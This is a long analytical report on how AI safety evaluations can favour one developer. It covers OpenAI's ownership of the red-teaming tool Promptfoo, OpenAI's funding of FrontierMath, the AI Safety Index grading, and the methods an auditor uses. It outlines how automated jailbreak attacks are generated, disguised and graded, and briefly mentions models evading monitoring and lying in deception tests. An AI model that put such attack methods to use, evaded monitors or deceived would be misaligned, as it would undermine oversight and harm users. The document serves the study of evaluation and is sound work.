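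The reasoning is sound within limits, and it gives companies some reason to be open. But it makes incident counts hard to interpret, because a high or low count could be a good or bad sign depending on how well the company was looking. METR acknowledges that a traditional pre-release test cannot settle this, since checking whether models are evading a company's monitoring requires deep access to its internal systems. Some company ratings reward disclosure more directly by giving points for it.

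It would be better for evaluators to report limited access as a finding. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. If a restricted evaluation found few problems, readers could then treat that as only weak evidence of safety.

Extending the invented example shows how weak a report of no incidents can be as evidence. If an evaluator has a 5% chance of finding each incident, independently of the others, the chance of missing all k incidents is 0.95^k. This stays above 5% until k reaches 59, so a report of no incidents is compatible with as many as 58. With a 75% chance of finding each one, it is compatible with no more than two. Real evaluators do not know these probabilities, but they can describe what they were able to examine, and a comparison could leave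 a company unrated where they saw too little.

Reporting the limits on access would not expose a developer that avoids looking for problems. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR recognised in 2025 that disclosure could give companies a reason not to look. An embedded evaluator could at least report that a company had no serious monitoring, whereas one with only API access might never find out.

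## When a developer owns or pays for the test: Promptfoo and FrontierMath

METR takes no money from AI companies, but other testers do, and a developer can also buy a test outright. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would acquire Promptfoo, a start-up whose open-source program red-teams applications built on language models, including models from OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI had earlier paid Epoch AI to write the core of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and it owns the problems it paid for.

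Ian Webster built Promptfoo in his spare time while leading a team at the chat company Discord, according to The Next Web's report on the purchase. He and Michael D'Angelo turned it into a company in 2024. They write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used it, that it has 130,000 active users a month, and that its users include teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. Promptfoo also lists Anthropic as a user.

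### How Promptfoo attacks and grades

The tester first describes the application's purpose. An attacking model then writes malicious requests to fit that description, guided by plugins that each cover one kind of risk. One plugin checks whether an assistant makes unauthorised commitments, so against a travel assistant the attacker might push it to book a flight. Promptfoo then applies strategies, which change how the request reaches the target. Some only disguise the text, for example in Morse code, while others use a model to rewrite the request after each failure. Finally, a grading model passes or fails the target's answer.

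Promptfoo's default settings are better suited to a company checking its own product than to ranking models. According to *Red team Configuration*, the program writes five requests per plugin, in English. If all five fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

Promptfoo mostly uses OpenAI's models by default. The same page gives GPT-5 as the default attacker, and Promptfoo's *About the Grader* gives it as the default grader. But Promptfoo's *OpenAI*, a guide to using that company's models, says built-in grading uses the newer GPT-6 Sol. For pass-or-fail rules that testers write themselves, the default grader depends on which company's account they have connected. Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric* lists GPT-5 for an OpenAI account, Claude Sonnet 5 for an Anthropic one and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a Google one. Two teams could therefore run the same test with different graders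 without choosing to.

The reliance on OpenAI began before the purchase. Microsoft was already telling users of its Promptfoo integration that the grader had to come from OpenAI or from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. There is also a practical reason, because Promptfoo warns that Anthropic may disable the accounts of people who use Anthropic's models to write harmful test cases, and recommends OpenAI's models instead.

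### The promises and the record since

OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and keep developing the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo promised to continue supporting models from a range of developers. D'Angelo also said the project would keep accepting outside contributions, according to CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*.

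OpenAI appears to have kept these promises so far. The code still has the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it, so OpenAI cannot take back the versions already released. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source packages, recorded a new version on 28 May 2026. Promptfoo's documentation now covers GPT-6.2 Astra, so work has continued since then. In *Promptfoo*, Cankurt lists releases since the deal, which added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though he calls the project's future unclear.

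The two announcements do not specify how long the promises will last or whether the people who train OpenAI's models may see data from Promptfoo's servers. They do not commit OpenAI to supporting rivals' new models as quickly as its own, and they give nobody outside the company a say over the attacks or the default grader.

OpenAI's ownership may already have stopped Promptfoo from publishing its own assessments of models, which had included DeepSeek's in January 2025 and GPT-5.2 that December. In August 2026 the newest post on its blog was from 12 March, three days after the announcement. The staff may just have been busy, but a company owned by OpenAI would find it hard to publish a credible assessment of OpenAI's models or a rival's.

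OpenAI also offers large companies a separate managed service. OpenAI's *Red teaming* limits that service to code and other assets that customers own or have permission to test, and requires OpenAI's written consent to look for vulnerabilities in third-party code. These limits help prevent misuse, but they could make it harder to use the service to compare rivals independently. The open-source program's MIT licence has no such limits.

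### How results could tilt without intent

No evidence has emerged that Promptfoo's results have become biased towards OpenAI since the purchase. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody appears to have published the obvious check, which is to run the same comparison several times with attackers and graders from different developers. Such a bias could arise in at least four ways without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

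Engineers who improve an attack need a model to try it on, and OpenAI's own models are the easiest for its staff to use. Attacks developed this way would probably work best on OpenAI's models and so make rival models look more resistant than they are, as OpenAI's replayed attacks probably did for Claude in 2025. If OpenAI then trained its models to resist the same attacks, the test would favour OpenAI's models instead.

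Users can read every attack in their results, along with the code for the attacks that run on their own machines. But Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists many attacks that run only on the company's servers, including all the plugins for harmful content and two of the three default strategies. Outsiders cannot inspect that code, and OpenAI could change it without releasing a new version of the program. Anyone who started an independent copy of Promptfoo would have to rebuild the server code.

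The servers also limit how many requests a tester can send to targets. According to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*, the limit applies even to testers who supply their own models for attacking and grading. A tester who reaches it partway through a comparison may end up testing the last model less than the first.

Yang and colleagues found that some models mark their own answers down, so a grader from OpenAI's family does not necessarily favour OpenAI. It may still apply OpenAI's idea of what counts as harmful. Users can read the grader's reason for each verdict, correct the verdict or switch to another grader. They need human labels, not just the code, to measure how often the grader is wrong about each developer's models.

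Switching is also more complicated than it should be. *Red team Configuration* says that one setting controls both the attacker and the grader, while *Configuring Inference* says the same setting controls only the grader. A tester who enters a Claude model for that setting might wrongly believe she has replaced both.

Testers who don't connect their own model account use Promptfoo's hosted grading, which sends the company each attack and the target's answer. When the target is a rival's model, Promptfoo, an OpenAI subsidiary, receives examples of attacks that work against it. Promptfoo advertises on its project page that prompts never leave the user's machine, which is not true of hosted grading.

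Slow support for a rival's new features could also distort results. When Promptfoo connects to a model through OpenAI's interface, which many other hosts imitate, it limits answers to 1,024 tokens unless it detects a reasoning model. If it failed to detect a rival's new reasoning model, it could cut that model's answers short or leave them empty. That would lower the model's score in a capability test, but in red-teaming an empty answer would probably count as resisting the attack. Promptfoo's own example for such connections turns the limit off, so a careful tester can avoid the problem.

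This is the easiest kind of tilt to check, because the public changelog shows when each feature was added. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* provide a baseline from before the deal, when it added support for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the same month, November 2025. A fair check would compare the release dates of several models from each developer with the dates Promptfoo added support for them.

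OpenAI's staff can also learn about new attacks before anyone else and prepare their models for them, an advantage similar to large developers' private testing on Chatbot Arena. The lead may be short for attacks in the open code, since every developer can train against them, but it could last much longer for attacks that stay on the servers. The public record shows when an attack appeared in the code, but not who knew about it before then or whether anyone trained a model on it.

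### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath has almost the opposite problem, because its questions have to stay secret. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 but did not reveal until December that OpenAI had paid for the work. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had set a record on it. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew wider attention to the arrangement in January 2025.

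Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI was setting aside as a held-out set. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

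The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and it accepted that it should have told them. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

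Epoch AI's reply to the LessWrong post overstated how independent the held-out set was, describing it as unseen by OpenAI and usable for independent checks. Epoch AI later clarified that the set was still unfinished and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately but could not vouch for it until Epoch AI had run its own test on the held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

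Epoch AI also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept to this, access could help it in ways that no rival could match. Without training on the problems, a company with the solutions can run each version of a model on them, study its mistakes and choose the version or settings that score best.

A held-out set of 50 problems can reveal such an advantage only if the advantage is large. Suppose a model scores 25% on the 250 problems for which OpenAI has the solutions. If the other 50 are equally hard, the model would have to score about 13 points lower on them before the gap was unlikely to be chance. OpenAI could also try to solve the 50 itself, which becomes easier as models get better at mathematics. Still, having the solutions to the 250 is a bigger advantage than having the other 50 questions, which developers of closed models receive during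 testing anyway.

OpenAI still had special access in 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. This disclosure now appears beside the scores, a clear improvement on 2024. Only 12 of the 338 problems are public, so rivals have far less material than OpenAI to work out why their models fail.

The current version of FrontierMath dates from 12 June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, or 42% of the original 350 in total. A developer with the solutions could have noticed some of these errors early by comparing the solutions with its own model's answers. The errors could also help detect leaks. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the old solution, and no natural mistake would produce that answer, the model was probably exposed to the solution.

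### What the money buys

Good tests are expensive, and few people other than AI developers will pay for them. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI, which contributed technical expertise as well as money. Promptfoo had only 23 staff when OpenAI bought it, and its founders expected to gain resources and access to research on how models work internally. If red-teaming becomes a standard part of Frontier, many applications that nobody would otherwise have attacked will get at least some testing.

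For most of Promptfoo's users these benefits probably outweigh the conflict of interest. A company looking for faults in its own application does not need a balanced set of attacks. The conflict becomes serious when someone uses the default settings to claim that OpenAI's models are safer or less safe than a rival's.

After the investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath, OpenAI could have funded the rest and left the problems and solutions with Epoch AI. It might have offered less money on those terms, since private access to hard problems is useful to a developer. With Promptfoo, OpenAI could let an outside body choose the default grader and inspect the attacks that run on its servers. Publishing those attacks would be simpler, but criminals could then use them and every developer could train against them.

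## Company ratings built on unequal disclosure: the AI Safety Index

Customers and policymakers often want to know which AI company is safest, rather than which model did best on one test. A rater comparing companies has to consider practices such as how thoroughly each one checks for dangers before a release, which outsiders learn about mainly from what the company publishes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) attempts this comparison twice a year, and the Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies.

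Staff at the institute, a non-profit that also campaigns on AI policy, collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities or protects whistleblowers. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (published plans for handling severe risks), existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The evidence runs to 3 June 2026 and comes mostly from company documents, research papers, benchmarks and news reports. The institute also sent every company a 35-question survey, and five returned it.

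Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the usual US scale, where A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0, with a plus or minus worth about 0.3. If three reviewers give a company B-, C+ and C in one domain, its score there is (2.7 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 3 = 2.33. The institute averages the six domain scores and rounds the result down to the nearest letter grade. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is a C because C+ starts at 2.3.

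| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Returned the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | No |
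| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

Anthropic led every domain except risk assessment, where the institute put OpenAI ahead for its broader evaluations and its range of outside testers. The evidence on outside testers is clear, since five organisations tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, while the institute lists only the UK AI Security Institute for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It is less clear that OpenAI's evaluations were broader. The reviewers' grading sheets cover five kinds of risk, and they list tests of all five for Anthropic and Google but no manipulation tests for OpenAI. In its summary, the institute names the same gap as a shortcoming of Meta's testing, but not of OpenAI's.

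Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework and run more tests. Reviewers criticised xAI for "gaping holes" in its testing and for the many sexualised images, some of them of children, that its Grok model had produced. This was also the first edition for which xAI did not return the survey, and the first with a separate indicator for major safety incidents, so xAI's fall may partly reflect changes in the evidence. Mistral, which was new to the index, came last. It had published no safety framework and did badly on benchmarks, and its chief executive dismisses warnings about extreme risks.

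### How missing evidence is scored

For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, every entry on dangerous capability tests reads "Not Mentioned". The grading scale for risk assessment defines an F as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled", so a company that ran no tests would probably get the same grade as one that ran them but published nothing. Z.ai also got an F, after telling the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. Dropping from a D- to an F lowers the score by 0.7 points, about twice as much as any other step between grades.

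Missing evidence does not always count against a company, however.

| What is missing | What the institute or its reviewers do |
|---|---|
| Published tests of dangerous capabilities | Enter "Not Mentioned", which lowers the grade |
| Information on whether outsiders can retrain the company's best model | Assume that they cannot, which helps the company |
| Proof that a Chinese company watermarks AI-generated content | Enter "Yes", because Chinese law requires it |
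| A score on one part of a benchmark | Average the other parts |
| Reports of retaliation against whistleblowers | Disagree, with some reviewers noting the clean record and others finding little to evaluate |
| Information on how companies protect their model weights, which few disclose | Leave the subject out of the index |

Each of these choices is defensible, but together they make a company's grade depend partly on which subjects it is silent about.

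Answering a question can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. The institute criticised the timing and recommended earlier testing. It has no information on timing for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and it did not make that recommendation to either. The index describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose the timing, but its grading sheet records that Meta completed outside testing before broad internal use.

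The sheet on current harms also lists survey answers about emergency response under Alibaba, apparently by mistake, since Alibaba did not return the survey. The answers may belong to Z.ai, whose incident response the institute praises. If so, reviewers may have given Alibaba credit for Z.ai's answers, and the two companies finished only 0.01 points apart.

Incident records depend on usage and outside scrutiny as well as company disclosure. A company with far more users will probably have more incidents, and journalists and lawyers will find more of them where the press and courts are active. OpenAI's entry describes several lawsuits and criminal cases, while Z.ai's consists of one complaint about data collection. That difference is weak evidence of which company's chatbot is more dangerous per user.

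### Same tests, different grades

Suppose the developers of the invented models Alder and Birch run the same eight tests, two each on biology, hacking, automated AI research and deception. Alder's developer publishes all eight, and Birch's publishes only the four on biology and hacking. A reviewer awards one grade point for each subject with published tests, so Alder's developer gets an A (4.0) for risk assessment and Birch's gets a C (2.0). If both score 2.0 in the other five domains, their overall scores are

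Alder's developer: (4.0 + 5 × 2.0) / 6 = 2.33

Birch's developer: (2.0 + 5 × 2.0) / 6 = 2.00

Alder's developer gets a C+ and Birch's developer gets a C, although they did the same work. This gap is slightly larger than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

A developer can also get a higher grade by publishing less. If both models lied repeatedly in the deception tests but only Alder's developer published the results, a reviewer who cares more about results than about coverage might mark down only that developer.

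The defence of grading this way is that outsiders cannot rely on tests they have never seen. Birch's developer may have run its unpublished tests badly or misread the results, and nobody else can check. Giving silent companies the benefit of the doubt would also encourage them to hide bad results. A company with good results usually has a reason to publish them, so it is fair to be suspicious when a company publishes nothing.

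This is a good reason to give Birch's developer less credit, but it does not show that Birch is more dangerous. How much to infer from silence also depends on the reasons for it. Chinese companies, for example, must submit some safety assessments to regulators and may see less need to publish them, so the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules. It also notes that no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the extreme risks in question, so those submissions would probably not provide the missing information.

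The index could instead count disclosure only in the information sharing domain and leave a company unrated in other domains where there is little evidence. But a company with a bad record might prefer no rating to a D.

### How much rests on shared tests

Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmarks that outside researchers ran on rival models. All four are among the nine indicators in the current harms domain. If the six domains were weighted equally, and so were the indicators within each domain, these four would make up 4/9 of one sixth, or about 7%, of the overall score. Meta has no score on any of them.

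Z.ai and Alibaba do much better on current harms, where their grades are only 0.3 points below OpenAI's, than on risk assessment, where they are 2.3 points below. This suggests that unequal disclosure explains part of the gap in risk assessment. It isn't proof, because a model can reliably refuse harmful requests even if its developer never tested it for dangerous abilities.

The averages for these benchmarks are also not calculated the same way for every company. Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark has five parts, including BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero on BBQ. Random guessing would get about a third of the questions right, so the scoring program probably failed to read the model's answers. Google's average of 0.87 leaves out the zero. Mistral's model scored 0.14, also worse than guessing, but its average of 0.67 includes that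 result. Mistral would average 0.81 without BBQ, and Google would average 0.70 with it. Applying either rule to both companies would shrink the gap between them from 0.20 to less than 0.07.

Alibaba benefited from having no score for attacks on AI agents, one of six tests from the Center for AI Safety on which lower scores are better. Its average over the other five tests is 56.3, slightly better than Google's 57.7 over all six. To stay ahead of Google, Alibaba would have needed about 64 or lower on the missing test, which only Anthropic and OpenAI achieved. On another benchmark, AIR-Bench, Google's average of 0.77 is lower than all four of its component scores, so at least one figure must be wrong.

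Most of the evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from the companies' own reports, and the companies tested under different conditions. Anthropic, Meta and xAI all used Cybench, the hacking exercises that CAISI also used. Anthropic made ten attempts at each of 35 exercises, Meta reported success rates for up to 30 attempts, and the institute's entry for xAI gives no number. These differences matter less than they would in a ranking of models, because reviewers were mainly grading how thorough the testing was. But the grading scale also covers how well a company controls serious harms, which is hard to judge from results that are not comparable.

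A company's grade can also combine evidence about several models. For xAI, the institute used Grok 4.1 for risk assessment, Grok 4.2 for safeguards against retraining and Grok 4.3 for the benchmarks.

### Objections and the institute's own position

Mistral, which releases open-weight models, told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his organisation had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

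Mistral has a point about some indicators. Releasing a model's weights counts against a company on whether outsiders can remove safeguards, but in its favour on user privacy, because customers can run the model themselves. But openness does not explain Mistral's benchmark results. DeepSeek and Z.ai also release the weights of their best models, and they scored 0.78 and 0.94 on AIR-Bench, while Mistral scored 0.40.

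The Future of Life Institute acknowledges many of the weaknesses in its method. It writes that relying on public information makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that letting reviewers choose their own weights reduces consistency. Reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

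The Future of Life Institute has a stake in the policies on which it grades companies. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. One indicator in the index covers companies' positions on AI safety laws. Another covers whether they have endorsed a 2025 statement that, according to the index, came from the institute. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe. A third indicator gives companies credit for returning the institute's survey.

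With equal weights, these three indicators would make up 5% of the overall score. Outside reviewers assign the grades, but the institute chooses the reviewers and indicators and collects the evidence. A company that tests its models carefully but opposes a ban could therefore lose credit over a policy disagreement. The effect was probably small in this edition. Z.ai got only a D for information sharing, even though it returned the survey and its chief executive was the only company leader to sign the statement.

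## How an auditor checks that rivals were tested equally

Outside evaluators have no uniform set of rules for testing AI models, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). But several organisations have written their own, and an auditor can start with the rules the tester claims to have followed.

### What the written rules require

The industry consortium MLCommons comes closest to guaranteeing equal treatment, in its chatbot safety benchmark AILuminate. It wrote more than 24,000 prompts per language, covering 12 categories of hazard. Half are public, for practice, and half are private, for the official test. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a single cloud service sends the prompts to each system, and a single grader, made up of several models, classifies the answers.

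MLCommons grades each system against a reference built from the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system gets "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating answers as the reference. This band is wide enough that if 2% of the reference's answers were violations, a model at 1.1% and a rival at 2.9% would both get "Good".

AILuminate tests every system in the same way, but its grader could still make more mistakes on some models than on others. It also covers only single questions and answers. A draft version for jailbreaks compares each system's safety with and without an attack, but for now MLCommons runs it only on open-weight models and withholds their names, so nobody can use it to compare developers.

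In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks for comparisons to use fixed tasks, scoring and budget. It also asks for reports to list the turns, tokens, attempts, retries, time and cost allowed, and to explain how the tester looked for cheating, refusals, leaked questions and broken tasks. Under the playbook, evaluators who measure the capabilities of OpenAI's own models must run at least a baseline in Codex, and OpenAI gives them advice on getting the best performance. This is sensible for testing one model, but it could make a comparison less equal. If evaluators then run a rival in a plain harness with no advice from its developer, they will have done more to get the best performance from OpenAI's model.

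METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' independence, access and transparency from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testers. AEF-1 bars the developer of the tested model from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that a competitor could still control the evaluator, who would only have to disclose the competitor's stake. This is a serious gap for comparisons, because a company can gain as much from a harsh test of its rival's model as from a lenient test of its own.

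Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in in 2025 and OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. He has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), takes a stricter position, arguing that no leading AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator. It also asks every such company to give evaluators the same access as its own senior risk assessors. If they all agreed, access would be much more equal than it is now.

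*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about tests in their model reports, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports with that standard. STREAM applies to one report at a time, so two developers could both comply after testing their models very differently, though readers would have a better chance of noticing the difference.

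Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail showing what a manual review of the tasks found, which unstated requirements the scoring depends on, what the organisers did about leaked questions, and a second score on any cleaner subset. His main example is SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI introduced it in 2024, but withdrew its support in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI found that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken and withdrew that recommendation too.

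Broken tasks can affect rivals unequally. Some tests reject a correct repair because it does not use a function name that appears only in the reference solution. A model that saw the solution during training could pass, while one that worked out its own repair would probably fail. OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task it audited, so outsiders cannot use the audit to recalculate the models' scores.

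Of these rules, only AILuminate's procedure and OpenAI's advice on comparisons call for giving rivals the same test. Neither would ensure that red-teamers attack two companies' models for the same amount of time and with the same skill.

### Settings and coverage

Suppose a tester reports that the invented model Alder failed 11% of 1,000 safety tests and its rival Birch failed 3.8%. An auditor has to decide whether Birch is really safer.

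The auditor begins by working out the settings of every run from the logs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to keep full logs of the model and the judge. They should also record the model version, the host, the version of the test code and every setting, and label each run as debugging, development or final. The auditor can use these records to make a table with one row per run and columns that include the harness, reasoning effort, length limit, tools, internet access and safeguards. Any column in which Alder and Birch differ needs an explanation.

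Logs are better evidence than the published description of the method, because a host may ignore a setting that the tester requested, as Epoch AI found with gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock. The auditor can also check the length of the answers. A model should usually write much more at maximum reasoning effort than at low effort, and if many answers stop at exactly the same length, the host was probably cutting them off. She should also check which model wrote each answer, since some services pass blocked requests to a second model.

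If the tester kept no logs, rerunning the tests is a poor substitute, because answers vary even at a temperature of zero and the host may have changed how it runs the model since the first test. Testers have good reasons not to publish every log. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends documenting methods openly but, according to the UK AI Security Institute, makes an exception for sensitive material such as details of jailbreaks. An auditor would need to see that material in confidence.

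The next table shows how many tests each developer's models received for each risk, language, tool, attack type and level of difficulty. In this example, differences in coverage explain the whole result.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on hard tests | 100 of 500 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Failures on easy tests | 10 of 500 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Failures on all tests | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |
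| Failure rate reweighted to half hard, half easy | 11% | 11% |

The two models are equally safe on hard tests and equally safe on easy ones. Alder looks almost three times as bad because half of its tests were hard, compared with a tenth of Birch's. To reweight the results, the auditor chooses one share of hard tests, w, and applies it to both models:

overall failure rate = w × (failure rate on hard tests) + (1 − w) × (failure rate on easy tests)

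Both models have an overall failure rate of 11% with w = 0.5 and 3.8% with w = 0.1. Unequal coverage can even make the worse model look better. If Birch had failed 25% of hard tests and 3% of easy ones, it would be worse than Alder on both, but its original overall failure rate would have been only 5.2%.

Reweighting is less precise when a model has faced few hard tests. Birch faced only 100, so its reweighted figure has a margin of error of about 3.9 points, twice Alder's. If Birch had faced none, the auditor could compare the models only on easy tests. She also needs to define "hard" independently of how Alder and Birch performed, for example by a third model's failure rate.

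The choice of w made no difference to the comparison here, but it often will. Suppose Alder fails 10% of hard tests and 5% of easy ones, while Birch fails 20% and 2%. Alder is safer overall only if more than about 23% of tests are hard. The tester should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results, preferably to match the requests the models will face in use.

### Effort, known results and grading

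The auditor then compares the effort spent on each model, measured in attempts, retries, token budgets and staff hours. Logs record most of this but usually not staff hours, so she may need timesheets. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed template for describing an audit, has fields for the computing power, time and money available.

An auditor should look closely at retries, because the word covers two practices. A tester may resend a request after a connection error, which is harmless if they do it for both models. They may also repeat a task because the model got it wrong, which raises that model's score, just as extra attempts raise an attack success rate.

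If the effort was unequal but the logs have timestamps, the auditor can recalculate the results for equal effort. For example, if red-teamers spent 60 hours on Alder and 20 on Birch, she can count only the first 20 hours on each. Equalising the hours does not correct for the order of testing, so she should also check which model the team attacked first. A team that attacked Birch second may have learned useful tricks from Alder.

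The auditor checks that each model was running properly by reproducing one known result for it, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond. The network similarly advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. When a company tests its own model against a rival's, reproducing the rival's result matters more, because staff are less likely to notice a fault in an unfamiliar model.

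A tester's score can match the developer's published score even when the tester's setup has a fault. A score of 90% on 198 questions has a margin of error of about four points, so this check could easily miss a fault that lowers the score by two or three. A mismatch may also come from the developer's side, for instance if it published the best of several runs. For red-teaming, the nearest equivalent is to run an attack already known to work on that exact version of the model. If the attack fails in the tester's setup, a filter may be blocking it, or the model may not be receiving it correctly.

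Next, people regrade a sample of answers from each developer's models without knowing which model wrote them. The network recommends checking an automated judge against people on a representative sample. Because the judge's error rates can differ between models, the auditor needs a separate sample for each. With 200 failed attacks per model, she can estimate a false positive rate of about 5% to within three percentage points. She also needs enough successful attacks, which may mean sampling extra answers that the judge flagged. She can then put the error rates into the Microsoft researchers' correction formula.

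Graders may still recognise a model by its style, so the auditor can ask them to guess which model wrote each answer. If there are two models and the graders guess right much more than half the time, the grading was not really blind. The auditor should then have less confidence in the grades, though they may still be right.

### Missing runs and publication terms

A comparison can also mislead if a tester does several runs and publishes only the best result, as developers could on Chatbot Arena. With five runs, each with a standard error of two points, luck alone raises the published score by about 2.3 points on average.

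The auditor can look for gaps in the numbering of the logs and compare the published runs with the host's invoices. If the tester paid for 60 million tokens and the published runs used 40 million, the tester should explain the other 20 million, which may have gone to debugging. If the tester excluded runs because of crashes or other faults, the auditor can calculate the result twice, counting those runs once in Alder's favour and once in Birch's. If the ranking is the same both times, the exclusions did not decide it.

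Dropped runs are much easier to find if the tester recorded a plan beforehand, a practice called preregistration. *PREP-Eval v1.0* is a protocol for preregistering AI tests. The network considers it best practice to approve the planned experiments, and even a draft report, before starting work with the model. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors run the tests before a release and commit to publishing the results at launch. If a company wanted its own harness, the auditor would also use a standard one and report both scores, so the company could no longer choose which to publish.

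Sometimes a developer publishes no scores for rival models. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, and gave no scores for other companies' models. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI tested any. The comparison may be fair to the two OpenAI models, but it provides no evidence about rival models.

Finally, the auditor compares the terms on which each developer let evaluators publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much its findings depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.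 With a table like this for each developer, an auditor could see whether one company's shorter list of problems might be due to stricter redaction.

The auditor should also ask who might have had a personal reason to be lenient or harsh. Drawing on METR's own disclosures, Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on the Anthropic assessment was in talks with the company about a job. The AEF-1 checklist still recorded no employment conflict, because it covers only people who work for a developer during the evaluation. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. When evaluators compare rival models, the conflict-of-interest question should cover past, current and possible future work for every developer involved.

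### When "no significant difference" means equality

Even if the audit finds no problems, a report of no significant difference between two models may only mean that the test was too small to detect one. Many readers will take it to mean that the models are equally safe. If Alder fails 5 of 100 tests and Birch fails 10 of 100, the difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from Birch being about 2 points better to its being about 12 points worse. A tester who wanted to report no difference could run fewer tests.

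An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. She then assumes that the models differ by at least that much and looks for evidence that they don't. She calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and concludes that the models are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin on either side of zero. The level is 90% because she allows a 5% chance of error on each side.

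For two models that both fail at rate p, with a margin of d, the number of independent trials needed per model is approximately

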